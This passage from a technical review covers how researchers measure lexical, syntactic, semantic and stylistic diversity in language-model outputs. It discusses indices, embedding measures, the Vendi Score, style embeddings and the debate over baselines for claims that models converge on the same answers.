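A template has to match exactly. A distance between trees also registers partial similarity, such as two sentences that differ by one adjective. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, compute one with the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel. The program labels each word in a tree with its word class, then extends each label with the labels of the words linked to it. After several rounds, each label describes a larger part of the tree, and two trees are close if they have many labels in common. With WL for the distance between two trees,

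syntactic diversity = sum of WL over all pairs of sentences ÷ number of pairs

where n sentences form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. SET T scores zero with the coarser tags because its four trees are identical.

Guo and colleagues compared six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with human writers on five tasks, using one output for each of 10,000 inputs. They measured lexical diversity with an average of distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 on samples of equal size, and semantic diversity with the average distance between sentence embeddings. For stories written from Reddit prompts, all six models fell below people on all three measures:

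| Diversity in story generation | People | Range of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 59.0 | 52.3–56.9 |
| Syntactic | 65.4 | 52.6–58.1 |
| Semantic | 44.9 | 41.9–43.9 |

Each row has its own scale, so the larger syntactic gap does not prove that the models differ most from people in syntax. The result also does not hold for every kind of writing. When the models continued Wikipedia articles, four of the six had higher syntactic diversity than the human text, and two of those four also did when summarizing news.

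Guo and colleagues also found that models used a narrower range of sentence structures than people did when writing stories. More than 99% of the models' syntax trees fell within the human range, but the models' range covered only 35% of the human trees for Llama 3.1 and 75% for Qwen2.5, the highest of the six models.

They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model. Instruction tuning generally raised lexical diversity but lowered syntactic and semantic diversity, so an evaluation that only counted words would have shown an improvement. Across their results, lexical and syntactic diversity were almost uncorrelated (0.13).

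### Shannon and Simpson indices over grammatical types

Ecologists describe the diversity of a habitat by how many species live there and how evenly the animals are divided among them. The same indices work for grammar if each construction counts as a species. If p1, p2 and so on are the shares of each type among all the constructions in a collection,

Shannon index H = −(p1 × ln p1 + p2 × ln p2 + …)

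Simpson index D = 1 − (p1² + p2² + …)

D is the probability that two constructions drawn at random are of different types. If a writer uses four constructions equally often, the Shannon index H is 1.39 and D is 0.75. If one construction makes up 85% of the uses and the other three 5% each, H falls to 0.59 and D to 0.27. Rare types affect H more than D. Raising e to the power of H gives the equivalent number of equally common types, which is 4 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

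Zamaraeva and colleagues applied both indices to opening paragraphs from the New York Times, published between October 2023 and January 2024, and to paragraphs that six base models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. For syntactic constructions, the journalists had an H of 3.342 and the models between 3.221 and 3.284. These values are equivalent to about 28 equally common constructions for the journalists and 25 to 27 for the models, a small but consistent difference. For lexical types, however, five of the six models exceeded the journalists' H of 4.727. The highest reached 4.877, equivalent to 131 equally common types compared with 113 for the journalists.

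*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Times paragraphs from February to May 2025 and six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GPT-4o. The journalists' diversity had barely changed since 2023. The newer models were less varied in syntax than the older ones, which were already below the journalists. The models' variety in lexical types fell more steeply, from above the human level to below it. Punctuation also became much less varied.

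The title attributes the decline to alignment, but several things changed at once. The older models were base models that simply continued a text. The newer ones received an instruction to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences. Their sentences came out very different in length:

| Writer | Average sentence length (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments | Sentences the grammar could parse |
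|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% | 93.4% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% | 96.4–97.7% |
| Journalists, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% | 94.8% |
| Instruction-tuned models, 2025 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% | 97.9–98.5% |

The newer models wrote hardly any short sentences or fragments, which have constructions of their own. A prompt asking for a well-formed paragraph could alone produce that pattern. Mistral 7B is the closest to a controlled comparison because both generations include a model of the same size, but its prompt also changed, and its average sentence grew from 18 to 26 tokens.

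Gude and colleagues also compared how long the parser took on sentences of similar length. For sentences of 31 to 35 tokens, it took an average of 13 seconds on the journalists' text from 2025 and 8 to 10 seconds on the newer models' text. The older models' sentences took about as long as the journalists'. The newer models' sentences therefore seem to be structurally simpler even at equal length, but simpler sentences are not necessarily more alike.

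Guo and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models makes it more plausible that instruction tuning narrows syntax, but it does not support the steeper fall in vocabulary, because lexical diversity was higher in the tuned models. One study measured types of word in news and the other measured sequences of words in stories, so both results may be right.

Changes in content may also explain some of the decline. Gude and colleagues found that the newer models avoided names, dates and measurements, and that GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. They suspect that developers trained the models to avoid statements that might be false. A paragraph without names has fewer of the constructions that names require, so this change in content would appear in the index as a narrower style.

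Like distinct-n, the indices pool a whole collection, so they cannot show whether the variety is within texts or between them. Guo and colleagues' tree distance has much the same weakness because it also pools sentences.

Zamaraeva and colleagues addressed this by comparing 12 individual journalists with each other and with the models. In their use of grammatical types, the journalists differed more from each other than from the models, and the models were all very similar. They concluded that a model writes like an "average" human author. A simpler explanation for at least part of this result is that the models all wrote from the same headlines, across every subject in the newspaper, whereas journalists tend to cover their own subjects. A random mixture of sentences by many journalists might look just as average.

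### Punctuation, readability and layout

Many features of style can be measured without a parser. A program can count commas per hundred words, compute a readability score from the length of words and sentences, or record whether an answer contains a header or a bulleted list. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more brackets in scientific text written by people, and more commas and possibly more dashes in versions that a model had modified. These features vary with the model and the task. GPT-4o, for example, used very few dashes in Gude and colleagues' news paragraphs, despite chatbots' reputation for using them.

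The Shannon index also applies to opening and closing formulas, since these are categories. All four sentences of SET T begin "Time is a", so H is zero if the first three words of an answer count as its type. The sentences of SET P have four different openings, so H is 1.39, the maximum for four texts. The same calculation on the last sentence of each answer would detect a habitual offer of further help if its wording stayed the same.

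For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer contains a list, answers are more uniform the further the proportion with that feature is from one half. If p is the proportion of answers with a list, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 5% or 95%. A model that never uses lists is therefore as uniform in this respect as one that always does. If a new version of a model went from 5% to 50%, readers would notice more lists, but the answers would vary more in layout.

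### A shift in the average and a loss of spread

The same distinction applies to every countable feature. A model's answers can differ from human writing on average, for instance by having longer sentences, and still differ from one another as much as human texts do. Homogeneity concerns the spread, which researchers usually measure as the variance:

variance = average of (value for one text − average over all texts)²

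A set's average link length does not show how much its sentences differ from one another. The two invented sets have almost the same average, 1.7 words for SET T and 1.8 for SET P. Every sentence in SET T has an average link length of 1.7 words, so the variance is zero, while the sentence averages in SET P range from about 1.6 to 2.1.

Real data contain every combination. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* also prints the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) beside each average:

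| Feature | People: average (standard deviation) | Models: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary richness (MATTR) | 38.5 (1.9) | 43.0 (1.8) |
| Repetition of words close together | 16.4 (4.1) | 6.9 (2.0) |
| Length in words | 273 (33) | 466 (89) |

Vocabulary richness shifted by more than two human standard deviations, with almost no loss of spread. Length also shifted, and the models varied more in length than the people did. For close repetition, both the average and the spread fell by about half. This fall in spread needs careful interpretation, because counts cannot go below zero and usually bunch together as they approach it. Relative to the average, the models' spread was slightly larger than the people's.

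Most studies of machine style report only the average difference between model and human text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures how far a model's text is from human text on established linguistic dimensions, and scales the result by how much two consecutive passages of human writing differ. It notes that a model would also fail to imitate human text if its output were markedly more homogeneous, a failure that the average difference alone cannot show.

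van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gives a particularly clear case of a shift. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories under three different instructions. All three models moved all 13 markers of style in the same direction. The rewrites had fewer contractions, function words and first-person pronouns, and longer words and more elaborate punctuation. A request to preserve the author's voice reduced the size of the changes by 32% but not their direction. If every story had moved by the same amount, the stories would still differ from one another as much as before. Two further results suggest that they did not: the rewrites lay closer together when van Nuenen plotted their stylistic features, and matching a rewrite to its original by style became much harder. For GPT-5.4 the matching succeeded 14.3% of the time, and for the other two models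 hardly more often than chance.

### Rewriting and the variance of complexity

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues mainly studied loss of variation between texts. They gave each text a complexity score, the average of five features: the Simpson and Shannon indices of vocabulary, the type-token ratio, the words that occur only once, and the average length of dependency links. They had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before the release of ChatGPT. They then compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting with Levene's test, which checks whether two groups are equally spread out.

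| Model and instruction | Research abstracts (originals 0.0090) | Reddit stories (originals 0.0091) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | 0.0070 | 0.0063 |
| GPT-3.5, improve syntax and grammar | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | 0.0071 | 0.0076 (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, improve syntax and grammar | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | 0.0064 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3 70B, improve syntax and grammar | 0.0111 (not significant) | 0.0069 |

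Sourati and colleagues summarize the effect as a significant reduction of 21 to 50%. Ten of these 12 comparisons show a significant fall, although one of the ten is only about 18%. Llama's grammar corrections made the abstracts more varied, if anything. The same texts are compared before and after rewriting, so differences in subject cannot explain the change. The rewrites also seem to have kept the original meaning. Four of the researchers compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and rated the similarity of information at 2.97 out of 3 on average.

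It is less clear which aspects of the writing became more uniform, because the "writing complexity" score mostly measures vocabulary. Only one of its five features concerns syntax, and another, the type-token ratio, depends heavily on text length. If the models made long texts shorter and short ones longer, the variance of the score could fall without any change in the writers' word choice. The variance could also fall because the type-token ratio cannot exceed 1, so texts that all move towards that limit will have more similar values. Reporting the variance of each feature separately, on texts cut to equal length, would help to rule out both explanations.

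Sourati and colleagues also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in about 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the monthly variance of complexity declined in all three collections, while the averages of the features rose. The variance of the abstracts had been falling since 2018, but it fell faster after the release. The share of texts that a detector classified as machine-written significantly helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. These are correlations over time, and a change in who was posting could also have narrowed the range of styles.

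## Embedding-based measures

Embeddings can detect some of the paraphrases that counts of words and grammatical labels miss. An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers of fixed length, 384 of them in the case of MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and popular model. The numbers act as coordinates, so each text becomes a point, and training arranges the points so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

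cosine similarity of a and b = (a1 × b1 + a2 × b2 + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The value is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Why most embeddings follow topic

*Same Author or Just Same Topic?* outlines the usual training method, contrastive learning, which trains a model on pairs of sentences, moving pairs that are close in meaning together and distant pairs apart. Some pairs come from collections in which people labelled how two sentences relate in meaning. Others are made without labelling, by pairing a sentence with itself as a close pair or with a random sentence as a distant one. Both kinds of data favour topic over form, because a model must learn to disregard wording to place paraphrases together, and the easiest way to separate random sentences is by subject.

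Qiu and colleagues add that developers train general-purpose embedding models mainly to match meaning and to find texts on the right subject. The pair of answers that their annotators found moderately similar in meaning but very different in form had a cosine similarity of 0.852. They also compared embedding similarity with other measures on 500 pairs of answers to questions from Infinity-Chat, the collection of real open-ended user questions that came with *Artificial Hivemind*. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.14 with similarity in list use, 0.08 with similarity in length and −0.02 with similarity in header use. Its correlation with other aspects of form was higher, at about 0.64 for overlap in wording and 0.53 to 0.54 for similarity in word classes and dependency links, perhaps partly because texts with the same content tend to use the same words.

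A "content embedding" therefore follows mostly content, but also some style. *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a student project by Ghods, Liu and colleagues, argues that studies of homogeneity have for this reason often mistaken differences in style for differences in meaning. They suggest embedding the same stories sentence by sentence, paragraph by paragraph and whole. They reason that style should affect all three levels, so any change from one level to the next must come from meaning. That assumption is doubtful, since layout and paragraph order are part of style but don't appear in any single sentence. They also describe a more direct remedy from earlier work, in which one language model summarizes every text as key points before embedding, so that all the texts are in the same style.

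### How tight the cloud is and how many directions it fills

A set of answers becomes a cloud of points. The most common measure of how tight the cloud is, mean pairwise cosine, averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. Many papers report it as a distance, by subtracting it from 1. Rao's quadratic entropy, or Rao's Q, is nearly the same thing:

Rao's Q = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs, including each text paired with itself

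For n texts, the mean pairwise cosine equals 1 − Q × n/(n − 1). In Schaeffer and colleagues' study of metaphors, the 50 answers a model gave about a topic had an average Q of 0.191, which converts to a mean pairwise cosine of 0.805.

A practical advantage of Rao's Q is that it can separate variation within models from variation between them. If every embedding has length 1, Q equals the total variance of the embeddings. When each model also contributes the same number of answers, the Q of the pooled answers is the average Q within models plus the variance between the models' mean embeddings. For the metaphors, the pooled Q was 0.341 and the average within models was 0.191, which leaves 0.150 between models, so a little over half of the variation was within models.

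Neither measure indicates how many different ways the texts vary. To find out, researchers split the variance of the cloud among perpendicular directions, starting with the one in which the points spread most. If p1, p2 and so on are the shares of the variance along each direction,

effective rank = exp(−(p1 × ln p1 + p2 × ln p2 + …))

participation ratio = 1 ÷ (p1² + p2² + …)

The effective rank and the participation ratio are the Shannon and Simpson calculations from the study of grammar, converted to effective numbers and applied to directions instead of constructions. Both equal 1 if all the points lie along one line, and 10 if the variance is split equally among ten directions. When the variance is split unequally, directions with little variance raise the effective rank more than they raise the participation ratio.

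Answer embeddings can be tightly clustered and still vary in many directions. Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, time had the most tightly clustered answers within each model, with a Rao's Q of 0.144. But it was also the second most diverse topic by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio. Most answers used the image of a river, and the small remaining differences pointed in many directions. Tightness is the relevant property for a claim that answers are alike. When a language model sorted the answers by idea, time was the second most concentrated topic, which agrees with Rao's Q and not with the other two measures.

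The choice of measure also affects how large a change appears. In another experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues asked for the metaphors in the persona of a poet who avoids clichés. Across the pooled answers, Rao's Q rose by 30%, effective rank by 175% and participation ratio by 224%. The effective number of ideas, based on a language model's labels, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a significant increase. That count is uncertain because the labeller could not assign about 40% of the new answers to any common idea. Still, more varied wording may explain some of the increase in effective rank and participation ratio.

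Two-dimensional plots of embeddings need similar care, because answers that overlap on the page may be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out. The two directions in a typical plot accounted for only 25 to 41% of the variance in these metaphors, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and reaching 90% took between 60 and 110 directions.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that responds both to tightness and to the number of directions. It estimates how many completely different texts would be as diverse as the set. The calculation starts from a table K that contains the similarity of every text to every other, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself. Dividing the table by the number of texts, n, and computing its eigenvalues gives n numbers that are never negative and always add up to 1. With λ1 to λn for these eigenvalues,

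Vendi Score = exp(−(λ1 × ln λ1 + … + λn × ln λn))

Suppose four texts all have the same similarity c to one another. One eigenvalue is then (1 + 3c)/4, which represents what the texts share, and the other three are (1 − c)/4, which represent their differences. At c = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.85 and three of 0.05. The large one contributes 0.138 to the sum and each small one 0.150, for a total of 0.588. The score is e to the power of 0.588, or about 1.8, so the four texts count as about 1.8 different ones. At c = 0.2, the eigenvalues are 0.4 and three of 0.2, and the score is about 3.8.

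The same four-text example shows how the measures differ. The last column describes two pairs of duplicates, with zero similarity between the pairs.

| Measure | All pairs at 0.8 | All pairs at 0.2 | All pairs at 0.33 | Two pairs of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rao's Q | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Vendi Score | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
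| Effective rank | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Mean pairwise cosine and Rao's Q cannot distinguish four moderately similar texts from two texts that each occur twice. Effective rank and participation ratio cannot distinguish a similarity of 0.8 from one of 0.2, because they measure only the shape of the differences between texts, not what the texts have in common. The Vendi Score gives a different value in each of these four cases. Friedman and Dieng found the duplicate problem in practice when comparing programs that generate molecules. Average dissimilarity ranked one program among the most diverse, but the Vendi Score ranked it last because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

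The Vendi Score cannot exceed the number of texts, or the number of dimensions in the embedding if that is smaller. Four answers can therefore score at most 4, however varied the model is. Friedman and Dieng applied the score to sets of five image captions, using overlap in wording instead of an embedding. Captions by different people scored 4.88 on average out of a possible 5, while captions from a decoder that searches for the most probable ones scored about 3.

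The number of texts also affects the Vendi Score well below the limit. Fifty texts with a pairwise similarity of 0.8 have a score of 3.5, while four texts with the same pairwise similarity have a score of 1.8. Dividing by the number of texts doesn't correct for this, since the scores become 0.07 and 0.45. Vendi Scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size, whereas mean pairwise cosine does not change systematically with set size.

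*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to small eigenvalues. The order-2 score uses the participation ratio formula. For the four texts with pairwise similarity 0.8, it is 1.4, while the original score is 1.8. A paper should therefore state the order along with the number of texts.

### Dependence on the embedding model

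Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items with known differences in diversity. They varied the number of groups, how evenly the items were divided among them, or how far apart the groups were. A measure did well if it ranked five such collections in the correct order. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, performed well on simulated points, but its average correlation with the correct order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77 on these sentences. The best measure, graph entropy, which measures how evenly each text's distances to the others are spread, averaged 0.88.

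Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. That advice may be too strong for research on homogeneity. Their groups were Wikipedia topics, so the test concerned content, and it used single sentences in far larger collections than the 50 answers per model that Schaeffer and colleagues sampled. The results also changed with the embedding model. With MiniLM, mean pairwise distance detected both the number of groups and their evenness poorly. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it detected both reasonably well, and with e5-mistral-7b-instruct, it detected evenness well but the number of groups poorly.

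Each embedding model also has its own scale. The same metaphors had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.805 under OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 0.831 under Google's EmbeddingGemma. A cut-off such as 0.8 is therefore meaningful only for a particular model. Comparisons can be more consistent across models than the scores themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, reached the same conclusions about their prompts with both models.

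Most embedding models also accept only a limited amount of text and ignore the rest, so an offer of help at the end of every long answer may never affect the score. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), a software package with 22 of these measures, can optionally embed a text in chunks and combine the results.

### Style embeddings

To measure style with the same formulas, researchers need an embedding that groups texts by how they are written. Few texts are labeled by style, but many websites record who wrote each post. Developers therefore usually assume that each author has one style and train a model to place texts by the same author close together.

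But authors also return to the same topics. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* used posts from 100 Reddit forums and found that 27% of randomly picked pairs of posts by the same author came from the same conversation and 56% from the same forum. A model can therefore often recognize an author by subject alone, especially if the posts by other authors are picked at random.

That study dealt with this by controlling for topic. Each training example consisted of three posts: an anchor, another post by the same author, and one by a different author. The different author's post came from the same conversation as the anchor, so a shared topic no longer indicated a shared author. The resulting embedding grouped posts by rather superficial habits. In one cluster, 97% of the posts had no final punctuation mark, compared with 37% elsewhere. Most posts in another cluster had curly apostrophes, and most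 in yet another had line breaks. The researchers expected the embedding to capture subtler features too, but these are hard to spot by hand.

In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) controlled content more tightly by having GPT-4 write the examples, with 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 style features, such as the active voice, contractions or long words. The sentences in each pair have nearly the same meaning, but one has the feature and the other lacks it or has less of it. The model is trained, for example, to place two active sentences about different topics closer together than an active sentence and its passive paraphrase. Annotators agreed with the intended labels 92% of the time. A few features, such as sarcasm and positive sentiment, are arguably as much content as style.

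### How well style embeddings ignore content

The standard test is the one that *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* introduced, in which a model has to match a sentence with another in the same style instead of a paraphrase in a different style. Random guessing would be right half the time. Patel and colleagues compared several embeddings on it, including RoBERTa, the general language model that both style embeddings start from, and LUAR, which learned to recognize authors without strict control of content:

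| Embedding | Formality | Complexity | Digits for letters | Contractions | Emoji | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no style training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| LUAR | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Same-conversation training | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| StyleDistance, generated examples only | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

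For every feature except formality, even the best embedding usually places the paraphrase closer to the original than a text that shares the original's style. The test is deliberately hard, because the paraphrase shares most of its words with the original and may differ from it by a single apostrophe. Without a competing paraphrase, StyleDistance matches styles correctly 87% of the time. These embeddings contain information about style, but a large difference in content can easily outweigh it.

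Published averages need checking before anyone compares them. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* reports 0.42 for its own best embedding, almost twice the figure in the table, though its results for formality and complexity are nearly identical to those of Patel and colleagues. The earlier paper's average counts every test item equally, and 89% of the items concerned formality or complexity. Patel and colleagues give each feature equal weight and include emoji.

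StyleDistance's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Its generated training examples covered the features in the test. When Patel and colleagues removed those and related features from the training data, the average score of the version trained only on generated examples fell from 0.31 to 0.18. *STEB* (2026), a larger benchmark of style embeddings, notes that StyleDistance trained on two of its eleven content-independence datasets. Without those two, StyleDistance's lead over the same-conversation embedding shrinks to about two percentage points.

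A stricter test is whether the representation retains any content at all. *Style or Content?* (2026) applies this test to style classifiers. It freezes the classifier, takes its internal representation of a passage in one style, and trains a linear mapping to find the same passage rewritten in another style. If the mapping succeeds, the representation still contains content, even if style dominates it. That content can affect diversity scores, because they combine everything in the representation.

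### Style embeddings applied to model outputs

Few studies have used a style embedding to measure the diversity of model outputs. Nearly all the work on homogeneity relies on content embeddings. One exception is a demonstration in *emb-diversity*, which compares 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same questions. It uses a general-purpose embedding for content and the same-conversation embedding for style:

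| Measure | Content: people | Content: models | Style: people | Style: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |

Essays by people and models have almost equal content similarity scores, but the models' essays are far more alike in style. The content and style scores come from different embedding models, so only the comparison between people and models is meaningful.

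The result is consistent with the complaint that chatbots all write alike, but two features of the design limit what it shows. First, both groups answered the same wide range of questions, which alone would make the content scores high and similar, even if the models' answers to any single question were much more predictable. Second, the human essays presumably came from hundreds of writers and the others from only a few models. A few people writing 826 essays would also show a narrower range of style than hundreds of people would. A fairer test would compare several essays by one model with several by one person.

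The style embedding may exaggerate how much more alike model essays are than human ones. It was trained on Reddit posts and is sensitive to missing full stops, lower-case letters and types of apostrophe. People vary in these habits but models hardly do, so model essays could score as almost identical even if their sentence structure or tone varied.

### Predictions for the two sets about time

The two invented sets of metaphors would make a useful small test of both kinds of embedding. We have not computed the results, but a style embedding should rank SET T as more homogeneous because its four sentences have the same structure. The gap would probably be small with an embedding trained on Reddit posts, since all eight sentences are tidy, complete and correctly punctuated.

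A content embedding should rank SET P as more homogeneous, because all four of its sentences describe time as moving water. This prediction is less certain, because the sentences of SET T share most of their words, including "time", and shared wording tends to raise the similarity of embeddings. In SET P, "We drift downstream, and the current never turns back" does not mention time, so the model might place it nearer to texts about boating. If a content embedding ranked SET T as more homogeneous, shared wording would be the likely reason. Shared wording could also make real answers that open with the same stock phrase appear more homogeneous.

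## What a similarity score should be compared with

A set of answers is homogeneous if the answers are more alike than some other texts, or more alike than one would expect, so an average cosine of 0.8 is not enough by itself to show homogeneity. A study also needs a baseline, or null distribution, which is the similarity to expect if the effect under test were absent. Suppose two answers about time have a cosine of 0.75. They look remarkably similar if the baseline is unrelated texts that score about 0.1, but only slightly more similar than expected if any two sensible answers to the same request score about 0.72.

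Much of the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* is about what to compare similarity scores with. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

### The hivemind argument

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended questions from Infinity-Chat and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and computed the mean pairwise cosine for each model and prompt. Their main results cover 25 of the largest or strongest models. The argument has four steps:

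1. A single model keeps giving nearly the same answer. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases (a case is one model on one prompt), while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.
2. Different models give nearly the same answers as each other. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models.
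3. The models converge on ideas as well as wording. Their metaphors about time formed two clusters, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver.
4. A sampling method designed to increase diversity, min-p, left most of the similarity in place, so developers need to change how they train models.

The 79% depends partly on which models are in the main results. Across the full list the figure is about 70%, with individual models ranging from 20% for a very small Qwen2 model to 92% for Qwen-Max.

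Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the conclusions drawn from the numbers but not the basic measurement, which they reproduced on metaphors with their own set of 15 models, most of them newer. To test the argument on the original data, they obtained the answers of 43 models from Jiang and colleagues and analysed the answers to 50 of the prompts.

### Random pairs and different ideas

The first objection is that the random pairs in step 1 set too low a standard. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated that comparison and found a median cosine of about 0.11 for random pairs. Such a pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt will score higher whoever writes them, because they share a subject and usually a format, so the comparison shows only that the models stayed on topic.

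Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline: pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified such pairs in two ways. For all 50 prompts, a clustering program grouped the embeddings, and they kept pairs from different groups. For 15 prompts, a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 answers each and assigned every answer to one core idea. The last row of this table gives the figures that Jiang and colleagues reported with min-p sampling:

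| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | almost none | almost none |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to a language model | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt and same model, any ideas | not reported | 81% | 61% |

The distance from the baseline to the 0.8 threshold shrinks from about 0.7 to about 0.1. Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas score above 0.8, so a score that high is weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a pair with a shared idea has a higher cosine than a pair without one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

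A single threshold does not suit every prompt, because the typical similarity of answers with different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another. Answers to the second prompt could pass 0.8 without any two sharing an idea, while answers to the first could converge heavily and never reach it. Infinity-Chat mixes very different requests, from a 100-word essay on the Roman Empire to another way of saying "fingers crossed", so a baseline for each prompt would be more informative than one cut-off.

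### The similarity that remains

The stricter baseline does not explain all of the similarity. In the original study, same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters, and 3.1 times as often as pairs the language model judged to have different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this remaining convergence is real.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the two sides of the comparison do not match. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of response pairs, but the chart it accompanies seems to follow the format of their main chart, which counts prompts by the average similarity of their answers. If the 61% is really a share of prompts, it should be compared with the share of prompts on which answers with different ideas typically exceed 0.8. That share is 11 of 50 prompts by clustering and 1 of 15 by the language model's labels,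 which would make the gap wider than Schaeffer and colleagues report. However, each of the original pairs comes from one model, while nearly all the different-idea pairs come from two, so some of the gap may reflect each model's habits of wording.

The similarity between models in step 2 looks much less striking when compared with the same baseline. The least similar models averaged 0.71, roughly what one would expect if they never had the same idea. The most similar averaged 0.82, which is clearly higher. The comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ, but it suggests that the evidence for convergence between models is weaker than the evidence for repetition within each model.

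The stricter baseline can hide shared style because it consists entirely of text by language models. If all the models share a way of writing that makes their answers more similar, the baseline rises too, and the comparison subtracts the similarity that researchers studying style want to find. For example, the four invented metaphors in SET T share one template, but their thief, candle, sculptor and train are different ideas, so pairs of these sentences would belong in the baseline. If every model adopted that template, their writing would become more uniform, but the measured excess over the baseline could shrink.

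Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing answers to different prompts. Pairs from the same model had a median cosine of 0.111, and pairs from different models had 0.109, so coming from the same model added almost nothing to similarity when the subject changed. The difference may be small only because the embedding they used, text-embedding-3-small, hardly captures style. It is a general-purpose embedding, and those mostly reflect topic. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the effect of style within a topic can't be determined without human answers.

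The labels add some uncertainty because no rule sets how finely to divide ideas. A labeller who splits one idea into several will count some very similar pairs as different, which raises the baseline. The clustering version is also partly circular, because it uses the same embeddings to define the groups and to measure the similarity between them. The two very different methods gave similar results, 0.72 and 0.70, which is reassuring.

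### One river, not two clusters

The two clusters in step 3 come from a two-dimensional plot. For the answers Schaeffer and colleagues obtained, such a plot captures only 18 to 19% of the variance. Clustering programs that used more of the embedding produced from four to 44 groups at their standard settings, though some coarser settings produced exactly two. The number of clusters evidently depends a good deal on the method.

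A more direct test is to read what each answer compares time to. Claude Fable 5 did this for both sets of answers:

| Answers | River | Next most common | Weaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study: 2,150 answers, 43 models | 90.2% | thief, 4.5% | 3.3% |
| Schaeffer and colleagues: 750 answers, 15 models | 80.5% | sculptor, 18.4% | 13.6% |

The shares can add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. As a check, a language model that had not seen the first set of labels reread 100 answers from each set. Its labels matched the first set on the main image for 96 of the original answers and all 100 of the newer ones.

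The original answers contain one dominant image and many rare ones, with no second cluster of any size. This refutes the two-cluster description in *Artificial Hivemind* but gives little support to the claim that the answers are diverse. Among the 617 newer answers that use a single metaphor, 85% use the river, and the effective number of images is 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. Of the 37 images in the newer set, 26 appear only in answers that list several images. Schaeffer and colleagues say that they are testing the two-cluster description and do not claim that the answers are diverse.

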